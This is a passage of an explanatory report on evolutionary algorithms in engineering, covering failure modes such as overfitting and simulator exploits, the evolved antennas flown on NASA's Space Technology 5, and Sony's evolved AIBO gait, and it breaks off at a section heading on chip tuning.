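# Evolutionary algorithms in real-world engineering: what was built, what failed and how it was checked

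## How evolutionary algorithms design things, and how a design can fail

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and makes new candidates by copying and varying the best. Since the 1990s engineers have used them to produce antennas, electronic circuits, robot controllers and program code. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces one branch of the idea to Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, who were students at the Technical University of Berlin in the 1960s. Schwefel co-wrote the paper, so he is partly describing his own work. The decisive experiment, in June 1964, used a jointed plate in turbulent air and two rules: change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, and keep the new setting unless it is worse.

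### The loop

Suppose a company wants a controller that stops a warehouse cart at a painted line. The engineer first chooses an encoding, which is a form in which a computer can store and alter a design. The cart's controller might be encoded as three numbers: how far from the line to start braking, how hard to brake, and how much to ease off when a wheel slips. A circuit might need a string of bits, and a program a tree of expressions. The search can find only designs that the encoding can describe, so a search over those three numbers can't produce a cart that stops with a parachute.

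The algorithm then fills a population with candidates, usually at random. Some engineers add designs they already trust, though Eiben and Schoenauer warn in *Evolutionary Computing* that no initial bias is better than a wrong one.

The algorithm then scores each candidate with a fitness function, the formula or measurement that turns the candidate's behaviour into the score used for selection. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that a walking robot's score could be the distance it covers before it falls. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem in the algorithm. Anything the engineer cares about but leaves out of the score has no effect on which designs survive.

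Selection picks the parents. The most widely used method, the tournament, draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. An older method, the roulette wheel, gave each candidate a chance of being picked in proportion to its score, so one very strong candidate could quickly take over the population.

Crossover builds a child from two parents, so a new cart controller might take its braking distance from one and its braking force from the other. Mutation changes a value at random. Most mutations should be small, because a search made of large jumps is a random walk, but the search can get stuck without some large ones. People in the field argued for years about whether crossover matters. The Berlin group did without it at first, while the American users of genetic algorithms considered it essential. Eiben and Schoenauer report that most people in the field now think it depends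 on the problem.

The children replace some or all of the old population, and the loop goes back to scoring. It usually stops when the computing budget runs out or the best score has not improved for a set time. The engineer then takes the candidate with the highest score.

Researchers who compare algorithms run each one many times and report averages. An engineer designing an antenna needs only one very good design, and Eiben and Schoenauer accept that large variation between runs is even desirable in that case. The engineer's success then depends on whether the chosen design is as good as its score.

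### Why engineers use it, and what it costs

Evolutionary algorithms are attractive mainly because nobody needs a formula for the solution. Many optimisation methods follow a gradient (the direction in which the score improves fastest), so they need a problem with a usable gradient. The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) states that an evolutionary algorithm assumes nothing about the objective except that it can be evaluated.

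Evolutionary search also helps with systems that can't be divided into nearly independent modules, or not in any obvious way. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands observe in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that human designers split a complicated system into such modules and then work on one at a time. An evolutionary search can instead vary the whole system and select designs only by their overall performance.

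Eiben and Smith give two more reasons in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. Random variation doesn't follow a designer's habits, so the search can produce shapes an expert would be unlikely to draw. Redesign is also quick because engineers can change the requirements in the fitness function and run the search again, as they did for the antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 spacecraft.

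Evolutionary algorithms are not the best tool for every problem. Eiben and Schoenauer call it a mistake to compete with high-performing numerical methods on problems where those methods work. Eiben and Smith repeat a saying that an evolutionary algorithm is the second-best solver for any problem: a method built by hand for that specific problem will often beat it, but might take years to build. The winning design is also not guaranteed to be the best possible one, and there is often no way to tell whether it is.

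Scoring candidate designs takes up 99% of the computation in most real-world problems, according to Eiben and Schoenauer. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, writes that a typical run for a robot controller involves hundreds of thousands of fitness assessments, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, write of millions. At one minute per trial, 100,000 trials on a real robot would take 69 days of continuous running.

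An evolved design can also be hard to understand. After the plate, the Berlin researchers evolved a nozzle for hot water that flashes into steam. The best shape they found was strange, and Beyer and Schwefel admit that it took a while before anyone understood the supersonic flow that made it so good. An engineer can use a nozzle without knowing why it works, but can't predict under what conditions it will stop working.

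### Scoring in a simulator or on the device

In evolution in simulation, also called extrinsic evolution, a computer model scores each candidate by predicting how it would behave. In evolution in hardware, or intrinsic evolution, the candidate runs on a physical device and is scored on what instruments measure. The Berlin plate was evolution in hardware. Eiben and Smith describe a later example, in which engineers scored control strategies for container cranes on a physical crane. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, mention a mixed case, a robot controller that Thompson evolved with the real circuit and real motors but simulated sonar echoes.

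Simulation is popular because it usually runs faster than real time, many copies can run at once, and nothing breaks. But it is not always faster than physical testing. Thompson and colleagues judged in the 1990s that simulating a robot's visual world took so much computing that real trials were quicker, and that detailed models of semiconductor physics often needed too much computing to be usable. Computers are much faster now, but more detailed simulations still take longer to run.

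Hardware has the opposite strengths. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, and adds a clock so that the brief moments in between cannot affect the result. These rules keep the real circuit close to the designer's model of it. Thompson and colleagues point out that evolution on a physical chip doesn't need this model or its rules, so the search can use physical effects that a designer would have suppressed. However, the finished circuit may depend on quirks of the one chip it was tested on during evolution. Thompson's tone discriminator is the best-known case.

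The sources differ on how much an imperfect simulator hurts. Eiben and Smith say one attraction of evolutionary algorithms is that they are less sensitive than other methods to noise and to inaccuracy in the models that score candidates. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, who had spent years moving controllers onto real robots, report that evolution tends to push simulators to their limits and over-exploit their bugs. They commonly saw simulated robots "explode" because, when the joints came apart, the main body flew forward at high speed, which earned a good score.

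Both can be right if they are about different kinds of error. Random noise raises one candidate's score and lowers another's, and a population can absorb it over many trials. The greater concern for engineering is a bug that reliably rewards some odd behaviour, because selection keeps every candidate that triggers it and breeds from them.

### A worked example

This example uses the warehouse cart again, with invented numbers. A controller starts each test with 100 points and loses one for every centimetre by which the cart misses the line. The fitness function is the mean score over three tests, all on a dry floor. Controller A brakes late and hard. Controller B brakes early and eases off when a wheel slips, which makes it somewhat less precise.

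| Condition | A: miss | A: score | B: miss | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, empty cart | 4 cm | 96 | 10 cm | 90 |
| Dry floor, half load | 6 cm | 94 | 12 cm | 88 |
| Dry floor, full load | 8 cm | 92 | 11 cm | 89 |
| **Mean of the three tests** | | **94** | | **89** |
| Wet floor (not in the search) | 90 cm | 10 | 15 cm | 85 |

A wins, 94 to 89. On a wet floor, A slides almost a metre past the line, but the search cannot account for that.

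Selection then makes the loss permanent. Suppose half the population is type A and half is type B, and each parent is the winner of a tournament between two candidates drawn at random. B wins only if both candidates are B, so if B's share of the population is *q*, its expected share of the parents is about *q*². Ignoring crossover and mutation, B falls from 50% to 25%, then to about 6%, then to about 0.4%. In a population of 100, that leaves less than one B on average after three rounds. An engineer who looks at the final population therefore probably won't find a cautious alternative that narrowly lost.

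The search itself worked correctly. If the wet floor had been a fourth test, A's mean would have been 73 and B's 88, and the same algorithm would have kept B.

### Where failures come from, and when engineers find them

The cart failed because it was tested under too narrow a range of conditions. Evolved designs can also fail because the measure was wrong, the simulator was wrong, or the requirements changed later. Engineers can tell these failures apart by what they would have to repair, whether the list of tests, the scoring formula, the simulator or the brief.

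Narrow tests lead to overfitting, where a design fits the tests used in the search so closely that it performs worse on other cases. The usual protection is a held-out test, which the engineers keep out of the search and use only to judge its result. They can easily spoil this test by rerunning the search until a winner happens to pass on the wet floor, because that makes the held-out test part of the search.

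A wrong measure produces a specification gap, which is a difference between what the fitness function rewards and what the engineers need. Suppose controller A stopped perfectly on every floor but braked so hard that boxes flew off the cart. Its score would be excellent, because the formula measures centimetres and doesn't include lost boxes. Lehman and colleagues think this is likely the most common way in which such algorithms surprise their users, although that is a judgement by experienced practitioners and not a count. I think most engineers would find their explanation convincing, because experts know things that they never write down.

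 Nobody adds a penalty for a solution too silly to have occurred to anyone.

An inaccurate simulator can cause two problems. A simulator exploit is a design that scores well because of an error or omission in the simulator, like the exploding robots. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a design evolved in simulation is built or run in the physical world. It can appear without any exploit, for instance because real sensors are noisier than simulated ones. The gap can be large. When Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis moved the best simulated controller for a four-legged robot onto the real machine, its real and simulated fitness values differed by more than 100%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted by Jakobi and colleagues, warned of "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones, but that was too pessimistic as a general rule.

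A design may be right when the engineers deliver it but fail later because the requirements change. For example, if the company adds a ramp to its warehouse, a controller that was never scored on slopes now has to stop on one. The engineers may be able to fix this easily by adding slopes to the tests and running the search again, but first someone has to notice that the old result no longer applies.

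Any of these failures can come to light during the search, in bench or field tests of the finished design, or in service. During the search, an engineer might suspect a score that is too good and watch the simulated cart. In a bench test, a tester might pour water on the floor. In service, the cart might hit a shelf. Validation means checking that a finished design does what its users need under the conditions of use, and most of it happens in the bench and field tests. Those conditions make up the operating envelope, the range of temperatures, voltages, devices and surroundings in which the design must work.

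The stage also affects whether outsiders hear about a failure. Lehman and colleagues say that most stories of searches gone wrong spread by word of mouth, because researchers saw the failures as a nuisance, fixed the bug and moved on. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about failures in service. The number of published cases at each stage is therefore weak evidence of how often failures happen there.

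Different kinds of evidence are also useful for different questions. A flight or product record can show that a design worked in the conditions it met, but rarely how it would have worked in others. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, because the experimenter can change the chip or the temperature and leave the rest alone. Transfer trials can measure a reality gap directly. Audits with held-out tests are good at exposing overfitting, but they depend on the quality of the tests. Developers' reports cover systems at a scale no laboratory can match, but outsiders often cannot repeat the measurements. Testimony can establish that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues, for example, published 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

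## The flight record: antennas evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5

On 22 March 2006 a rocket put three small NASA satellites into orbit, each carrying an antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary algorithm. The mission, Space Technology 5 (ST5), was meant to test new components in space and measure the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite weighed about 25 kg and measured roughly half a metre across. In *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle, the project's deputy manager, and Webb, its systems engineer, call the antennas the first evolved hardware flown in space.

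ST5 is a good case study because the designers published their fitness functions in detail and because the mission's orbit changed while they were testing the first antenna. The designers report that this antenna met its original requirements, but it was of no use in the new orbit.

### What the antenna had to do

The antenna had to carry the radio link between a satellite and a 34-metre dish on the ground. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the mission's initial requirements.

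Most of the difficulty lay in the gain, which is how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction compared with an ideal antenna. Gain is measured in dBic, where "ic" means that the ideal antenna is isotropic (it radiates equally in all directions) and circularly polarised (its wave turns like a corkscrew). At 0 dBic an antenna matches the ideal one, at 3 dBic it sends out about twice the power in that direction, and at -5 dBic about a third. ST5 needed at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees, all the way round. These angles are called elevations in the papers but are measured from the antenna's axis, so 0 degrees is straight up and 90 degrees is the horizon.

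The requirements also limited the power that bounces back from the antenna towards the transmitter. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which compares the highest and lowest voltage along the feed line. A ratio of 1 means no power bounces back. The mission required a ratio below 1.2 at the transmit frequency, 8470 MHz, and below 1.5 at the receive frequency, 7209.125 MHz. Those limits allow about 0.8% and 4% of the power to bounce back. The antenna had to weigh under 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm (six inches) high and wide.

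The mission also had a "desired" pattern with more gain near the horizon, rising to 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90. With that pattern in mind, NASA's contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound round a common axis) by hand. Lohn and colleagues report that the helix did not strictly meet the compulsory gain pattern but that the mission managers accepted it anyway, so the compulsory requirements did not exactly match what the managers wanted.

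### The first design

Lohn's group limited the search to wire antennas with four identical arms around a central feed, each arm turned 90 degrees from the next. The algorithm evolved only one arm, which kept the encoding small, and the software copied it three times to complete the antenna.

The encoding was a small program for building an arm. One command adds a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and three others rotate the building direction about the x, y or z axis. The commands form a tree, and where the tree forks, the wire forks too. For example, a program that turns 30 degrees about the vertical axis and then adds 1 cm of wire gives an antenna with four straight spokes. The winning program was much longer than necessary, with runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough. This did no harm because the program's length did not affect the score.

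The score was the product of three numbers, and the algorithm looked for the lowest result:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first factor covers the reflected power, and lower is better. It multiplies the two standing wave ratios, after adding a penalty of twice the excess to a transmit ratio above 1.15 or a receive ratio above 1.25. An antenna exactly at the permitted limits, 1.2 for transmit and 1.5 for receive, counts as 1.3 and 2.0, so its factor is 2.6. The penalty strongly favours antennas inside the limits. Ratios below 1.1 count as 1.1, so the best possible factor is 1.21 and lowering a ratio further doesn't improve it.

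The second factor covered the gain, which the software sampled at nearly 800 points, every 5 degrees from 40 to 90 degrees and every 5 degrees around the circle. For each point below 0.5 dBic, the software calculated the shortfall, and the factor was 1 plus a tenth of the total. The third factor started at 1 and rose by 0.1 for every point where the gain fell below about 0 dBic, the actual requirement.

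Suppose two candidates both have the best possible first factor and differ only at ten sample points. The first has a gain of 0.3 dBic there, which is legal but below the target. Its gain factor is 1.2, its outlier factor is 1, and its score is about 1.45. The second has a gain of -0.5 dBic at the same points, which raises both factors to 2 and the score to 4.84. A drop of 0.8 dB at about 1% of the points makes the score more than three times as bad.

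The designers set the target at 0.5 instead of 0 to leave room for errors in the simulation, a safety margin that practitioners also recommend as a general method. To allow for manufacturing errors as well, the software scored each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. An antenna that worked only if someone bent the wire perfectly would therefore score poorly. Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved with this noise also tended to work across a broader range of frequencies.

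The designers did all this scoring in a simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, so modelling the whole craft for every candidate would have taken too much computing. Instead, they treated the deck under the antenna as an infinite flat sheet of metal during the search. They then checked good designs on a finite sheet with the real deck's shape and size. This check matters because an infinite sheet has no edges, and the search could in principle have found designs that depend on having none. Lohn and colleagues report that the approximation was accurate enough to produce several good designs.

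They also ran a second algorithm, which described an arm without forks by the coordinates of its bends. Its score left out reflected power and penalised gain below 3 dBic between 40 and 80 degrees. The group built the best antenna from each algorithm. According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, the computers took about 10 hours to complete the initial design.

The forked antenna, ST5-3-10, looked like a small bent twig. Lohn and colleagues measured it in an anechoic chamber (a room whose walls absorb radio waves) at Goddard Space Flight Center and called it "100% compliant" with the performance requirements. In the same paper, they reported that its measured standing wave ratios, which indicate how much power is reflected, were slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring the values within the limits. That explanation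 is plausible, but their claim of full compliance relied on this prediction for reflected power.

They also wrote that the antenna's gain fell off steeply within 20 degrees of straight up. They explained that this was acceptable because, given the spacecraft's orientation towards the Earth, there was no gain requirement at those angles.

### A new orbit

ST5 was supposed to share a large rocket with another satellite and reach a geosynchronous transfer orbit, a long ellipse whose far end is about 35,000 km up. No shared ride became available, so the project turned to its own small rocket, the Pegasus XL, and NASA Headquarters approved the new plan in March 2004 (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004, *Space Technology 5*). The Pegasus could not reach the original orbit even with just the three satellites on board, so the team chose an elliptical path over the poles, between 300 and 4,500 km up.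 By then the team was two years past its main design review and well into building hardware, and it wanted to change the satellites as little as possible.

The antenna was one of the parts that had to change. From 35,000 km, the Earth is a disc about 18 degrees across, but from 300 km it spans about 145 degrees, and a ground station can appear at far more angles. The project therefore added a requirement for a gain of at least -5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees. Linden, Hornby and colleagues wrote after the launch that the change came while the first evolved antenna was undergoing flight-qualification testing. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a later NASA document, gives the same order of events.

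The new requirement of -5 dBic is mild, only about a third of the ideal antenna's power. But the four-arm design sent out almost nothing straight up (a null), which Linden and colleagues attributed to its symmetry.

A point directly above the antenna is equally far from matching places on all four arms, so their waves take the same time to reach it. A vertical current radiates nothing straight up, so only the horizontal part of the current matters there. If that part is (x, y) in the first arm, the quarter turns between arms make it (-y, x), (-x, -y) and (y, -x) in the others. The four add up to zero for any x and y, so the waves cancel however the wire is bent. Away from the axis, the distances differ and the waves no longer cancel completely.

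The hand-made helix also has four arms, but a circuit in its base feeds them with delays of a quarter of a cycle, so the currents don't cancel overhead. The evolved antenna has no such circuit. Its designers had listed this as an advantage because it removed a step in design and fabrication, but it also left the antenna with a dead spot overhead.

None of this could have shown up in the score, because the first fitness function began sampling at 40 degrees. Two antennas that performed equally from there outwards scored the same, even if one had a null overhead, at 0 degrees, and the other radiated strongly there.

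The antenna failed because the requirements changed, not because the designers blundered or evolution exploited a loophole. The first score left out the overhead region because the first mission didn't need it. The designers had seen this weakness and published it in 2003, before the orbit changed. The project discovered the failure on the ground, about two years before launch.

### The second design

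According to Linden and colleagues, the group changed both the fitness function and the type of antenna for the redesign. Changing the fitness function alone would not have worked, because every antenna that the old encoding could describe had four identical arms on one feed, and so had the null. A person had to see that the symmetry was the problem and remove it. People often leave this out and say that the group changed the fitness function and ran the search again. Eiben and Smith tell it roughly that way, and so do Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), who credit the speed of the redesign to "adjusting our fitness function" in the abstract of *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

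The new encoding allowed only a single arm, with no copies, and banned forks in the wire. In 2003 the designers had called the forked antenna "slightly difficult" to make without automated machines for bending and soldering. Linden and colleagues later wrote of difficulties in building forked antennas to the required precision. The first score allowed for small errors in the wire but did not account for how hard the antenna was to make. The people building the antennas found this small gap in the specification. The designers closed it by banning forks, which was simpler than devising a formula for how hard an antenna is to build.

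The part of the score for reflected power stayed the same. The gain part became more detailed, with a target and a lower "outlier" limit for each angle. From 0 to 80 degrees the target was 2.0 dBic and the outlier limit 0.0. At 85 and 90 degrees they dropped to -3.0 and -5.0. The penalty at each sample point followed three rules:

- If the gain reaches the target, the penalty is zero.
- If the gain lies between the outlier limit and the target, the penalty is the distance to the target.
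- If the gain is below the outlier limit, the penalty is the whole distance from target to limit, plus three times the distance below the limit.

With a target of 2.0 and a limit of 0.0, a gain of 1.0 has a penalty of 2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0. A gain of -1.0, which is 2 dB lower, has a penalty of 2.0 + 3 × 1.0 = 5.0, five times as large. The software then multiplied each penalty by a weight that depended on the angle and the frequency. In the transmit band, the weight was 4.0 at 70 degrees and 0.4 from 0 to 35 degrees.

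| Gain at the sample point | Penalty before weighting | Weighted penalty at 70° | Weighted penalty at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 dBic or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 dBic | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 dBic | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| -1.0 dBic | 5.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| -5.0 dBic | 17.0 | 68.0 | 6.8 |

The last row shows how the score relates to the new requirement. An antenna with a gain of -5 dBic at 20 degrees meets the requirement but still receives a penalty of 6.8 points, so the search still favors higher gain at that angle. The penalty for a deep null is much larger. At -20 dBic straight up, it is 62, or 24.8 after weighting, whereas the first function would have added no penalty.

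Carlisle and Webb write that the designers aimed to maximise gain towards the zenith, to suit a ground station at McMurdo in Antarctica. The published weights don't quite fit that description, since a shortfall at 70 degrees counts ten times as much as the same shortfall overhead. However, the new score did include gain at the zenith, which the earlier score had left out.

The third part of the score also changed, from a count of bad points to a measure of smoothness based on how much the gain varies around the circle at each elevation. Smoothness matters because, as the satellite spins, different sides of the antenna face a ground station, and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall. Linden and colleagues give the spin as about 40 revolutions a minute, while Webb, Carlisle and Slavin, in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*, give about 20, but the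 same reasoning applies at either speed.

Lohn, Linden and colleagues report in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (2005) that they evolved, built and tested two new antennas within a month of the change. One of them, ST5-33-142-7, passed its tests in the anechoic chamber at Goddard, and the project approved it for flight. Webb and colleagues compare the result to "a small tree made from a bent paper clip".

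### What flew

Each satellite had two antennas, one on the top deck and one on the bottom, which together covered nearly every direction. Evolution designed only one of them, though retellings can leave the impression that it designed both. Carlisle and Webb state that the evolved antenna faced north and the contractor's helix faced south. Three of the six antennas in orbit were therefore evolved, and *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) gives the same count.

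Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices achieved an efficiency of 38%, a helix with an evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The 80% combination is the one that flew. The caption to the published mock-up measurements identifies the evolved antenna as ST5-104.33, but the text gives ST5-33-142-7 as the one launched. The figures may therefore come from a related design, not the antenna that flew.

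Even so, the gap between 38% and 80% is large. It exists because the helix needed a matching network, a printed circuit board with several small components between the feed line and the wires. The evolved antenna needed none, so the builders soldered its wire straight to the connector. Webb and colleagues put its efficiency at over 90% for this reason. It also has fewer parts that could break, although the designers say only that this "may result in greater reliability".

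Carlisle and Webb report that the project used the evolved antennas extensively throughout the mission and that the antennas "performed very well". They mention no antenna failures. The satellites completed their planned 90 days, and the team finished shutting them down on 30 June 2006, 100 days after launch.

There are reasons to trust this verdict. Carlisle and Webb did not design the antenna, and they report that the sun sensors gave false pulses in orbit and that the experimental heat-control coatings had some problems. They would probably have mentioned a bad antenna too.

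But the verdict rests on limited evidence. Carlisle and Webb report that the error-correction chip handled about 330 million frames of data without a single bit error, but they give no measurement of the antennas' signal strength in orbit to compare with the laboratory curves. Both antennas on a satellite fed the same radio through a splitter, so the good data don't show how much each antenna contributed. Carlisle and Webb also thank the antenna's designers for their contributions, so their assessment isn't wholly independent. The full validation report is export-controlled and open only to US persons who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

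The flight showed that an evolved antenna can survive a rocket launch and work in orbit for about three months. Three copies on one mission provide little evidence of reliability over the ten or fifteen years a commercial satellite might fly. ST5 existed to test new technology, and in 2003 the designers gave this as a reason to fly an evolved antenna. A project manager who wanted to avoid the unexpected would have had less reason to approve one.

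### As good as the hand-made antenna, or better?

Over the years, the designers changed how they compared their first two evolved antennas with the contractor's hand-made one. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, a chapter written during flight-qualification testing, calls the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Lohn, Hornby and Linden used the same chapter when they entered the work for an award for human-competitive results, and the 2008 paper also uses the word "comparable". By 2011, Hornby and colleagues wrote that both evolved antennas had "outperformed" the hand-made one.

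Both words are defensible, because the two teams had different aims. The contractor designed for the "desired" pattern and put the helix's best gain between 75 and 90 degrees at the transmit frequency. The evolutionary group used a single target of 0.5 dBic for the forked antenna and got high gain, 2 to 4 dBic, over a wider range of angles. Someone who cares most about gain near the horizon would therefore favour the helix, while someone who wants even coverage would favour the evolved antenna. The earlier word is safer because it describes what both teams could see at the time and comes from people who had good reason to claim more.

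The orbit change made the comparison even more lopsided. Carlisle and Webb note that the helix flew with a beam shape developed for the original orbit, while the evolved antenna on the opposite deck had one developed for the new orbit. They list better coverage among the evolved antenna's advantages. That advantage may come partly from evolution and partly from the fact that only the evolved antenna was redesigned. Nobody flew a helix redesigned for the low orbit, so the two effects can't be separated using the flight record.

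The speed of the redesign is the stronger argument, and Carlisle and Webb call it the most significant advantage. The designers themselves also estimated that the first evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, against five for the helix. That estimate covers only one antenna of each kind and probably doesn't count the years that Linden and others had already spent on software for evolving antennas. The two groups were also only partly in competition. They worked independently at first, but Webb and colleagues say that the flight antenna was a partnership with New Mexico State University, which had made the helix.

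### Later antennas

The same group then took on a harder problem, designing antennas for NASA's planned TDRS-C satellite. Tracking and Data Relay Satellites pass signals between other spacecraft and the ground, and TDRS-C was to carry a phased array of 46 small antennas whose combined signals form a beam. Each antenna needed a gain of more than 15 dBic straight ahead and more than 10 dBic out to 20 degrees on either side. These gains are much larger than ST5 required, but over a much narrower range of directions.

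Linden and colleagues chose a crossed Yagi, a row of wire crosses along a central axis. They encoded each design as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The first number set the antenna's height, between three and four wavelengths, and the rest came in pairs that set the spacing and size of each cross. They searched partly with an evolutionary algorithm and partly with a stochastic hill-climber, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the ones that help. They also included a safety factor in the score and checked the result in a second simulator to guard against errors peculiar to the first.

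The original specification called for two types of element, one that only receives and one that also transmits. The search found a single design that satisfied both, which would have saved on testing and assembly. Linden and colleagues built the best antenna and report that its laboratory results corresponded well with the simulation. It was a prototype for a satellite due to fly some years later, so these results don't add to the flight record.

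Simulation and measurement probably matched so closely, here and on ST5, largely because the physics of a thin metal wire is well known and the simulators had been in use for decades. A robot's foot on a carpet is much harder to simulate. Linden and colleagues say that evolutionary design can help wherever simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough.

Lohn and Linden also worked with evolved antennas for LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014, so ST5 is probably not the only mission to have benefited from the method. The GENETIS project evolves antennas for detectors that pick up radio pulses from high-energy neutrinos in Antarctic ice. It scores each candidate by how sensitive the whole simulated detector would be to neutrinos, instead of by gain at a list of angles. This fitness function is closer to what the physicists want, but it depends on simulating more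 physics, and the improvement that the group published in 2023 was simulated.

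## Product records: evolved designs sold or put into service

NASA flew three evolved antennas, and its engineers knew roughly what conditions the antennas would meet. Products made by the thousand are harder to prepare because buyers decide where to use them. A robot dog, for example, has to walk on whatever carpet its owner has. Manufacturing differences add another difficulty, since a phone chip has to work although no two are made exactly alike.

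Developers have described two products with evolved designs in some detail. Sony's AIBO robot dog walked with an evolved gait. In Japan, engineers tuned each unit of a filter chip for mobile phones individually with a genetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm that typically stores each design as a string of bits or numbers). Some accounts add the nose of Japan's N700 Shinkansen train, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

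### The robot dog's gait

Gregory Hornby, who later worked on the ST5 antennas, was a visiting researcher at Sony from 1998 to 1999. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, Takamura and colleagues, 2005) describes his work there with three Sony engineers to develop a dynamic gait, one in which the robot would topple if it froze in mid-stride. Sony's laboratory had already made slow crawling gaits by hand. It had also made a pace gait by hand, in which the two legs on one side swing together, but this sometimes moved the robot backwards. The engineers never managed to make a working trot by hand, in which diagonal pairs of legs swing together.

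The robot's software moved each foot along a smooth repeating path, and 61 numbers defined a gait. In the first experiments, on a prototype, the group fixed some of these numbers and tied others together, leaving 20 for the algorithm to choose.

The robot scored every gait itself, in a walled pen with a strip of coloured cloth at each end. It turned until one strip was centred in its camera view, measured the distance to it, and walked towards it for seven seconds. It then stopped, turned its head to find the strip again, and calculated how far it had travelled and how far it had veered. The score was speed multiplied by straightness. A gait that covered 1,000 cm a minute with a straightness of 0.5 would score 500, the same as a perfectly straight gait at half the speed. If the robot fell, the gait scored zero, and the robot got up by itself and tried the next one.

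The group used no simulator, so there were no simulator errors to exploit, but the robot's sensors also made errors. The same gait could get quite different scores, so the group averaged three trials. Even then, a bad distance reading sometimes gave a poor gait a very high score. Only a better-scoring gait could replace an existing one, so a lucky gait could stay in the population for a long time and pass on its parameters. To correct this, the group tested a gait again after it had been a parent four times.

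Hornby and colleagues could not remove every error. After lining itself up, the prototype took a second to switch to the new gait and often turned slightly as it did so, which lost it points for straightness even if it then ran straight. They concluded that the differences in score between the top gaits had become mostly luck, and the population stopped improving.

The best early scores were also misleading. One random gait in the first population moved at nearly 5 metres a minute and scored almost as well as the best hand-made gait, but it stuttered, bounced on the spot and frequently turned. The engineers found this small specification gap by watching the robot.

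| Gait | Robot | Origin | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Prototype | Hand-made | 5 m/min |
| Fast crawl | Prototype | Hand-made | 6 m/min |
| Trot | Prototype | Evolved | 6.5 m/min |
| Pace | Prototype | Evolved | 10.2 m/min |
| Trot used in the product | ERS-110 | Evolved on rough ground | 9 m/min |

The evolved pace was much faster than any gait the laboratory had developed by hand. The evolved trot was less successful because the robot still dragged a third leg along the ground. Hornby and colleagues suspected that the hardware was the cause, because a body that can't twist in the middle has trouble lifting two diagonal legs high enough.

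### Rods on the carpet

A more serious weakness for a consumer product was that the prototype's gait parameters often gave quite different results on another surface or on another robot of the same type. The group had evolved the gaits on fairly smooth carpet, where barely lifting the feet was no disadvantage. Individual robots also differed slightly in manufacture and calibration.

For the ERS-110, the first AIBO that Sony sold, the group laid plastic rods across the robot's path, on the theory that a gait that copes with difficult ground should also cope with easier ground. A robot that took low steps now caught a foot and fell, so its gait scored zero and soon dropped out of the population. By the end of the runs, the gaits had steps high enough to clear the rods.

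After some trial and error, the group settled on six rods, placed so that the front and rear legs would each have to cross at least two in a typical trial. Too few rods made no difference, and with too many, the robot kept stepping on them and turning, so good gaits got bad scores.

They ran the search three times with the rods and three times on plain carpet. Each run took 500 evaluations and about 25 hours. They then tested the best gait from each kind of ground on four surfaces, using three robots. The gait evolved among the rods had the higher average speed on all four.

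This is good evidence that rougher ground helped, but the comparison involved only two gaits. A gait can also have a good average over three robots while working badly on one of them.

Sony sold a later gait. The group made slightly altered copies of a good gait from an earlier run and used them as the starting population for another search on the rough surface. This produced a trot at 9 metres a minute, much faster than the earlier ERS-110 gaits. Hornby and colleagues report that Sony's quality assurance department approved the trot and that Sony used it in the consumer AIBO, but they don't describe the department's tests. The published trial on four surfaces therefore supports the training method, but the main evidence for the gait that customers received is Sony's approval.

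The group also entered the work for an award for human-competitive results. In that entry, which has the same title as the paper, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues say that Sony had sold more than 10,000 ERS-110s worldwide. Neither the paper nor the entry contains data on how the gait performed in people's homes.

Later results suggest that the hand-made gaits were not hard to beat. Stone, whose University of Texas team used AIBOs to play robot football, lists Hornby's 1999 gait at 170 mm a second, which matches the prototype's 10.2 metres a minute. He also lists gaits that football teams had tuned by hand by 2003, at 230 to 254 mm a second, or about 14 to 15 metres a minute. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those teams had a later model of robot and a strong reason to want speed. Evolution did beat the gaits Sony's engineers had made at the time, but that doesn't show it could beat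 the best gaits people can make by hand.

### Tuning every chip separately

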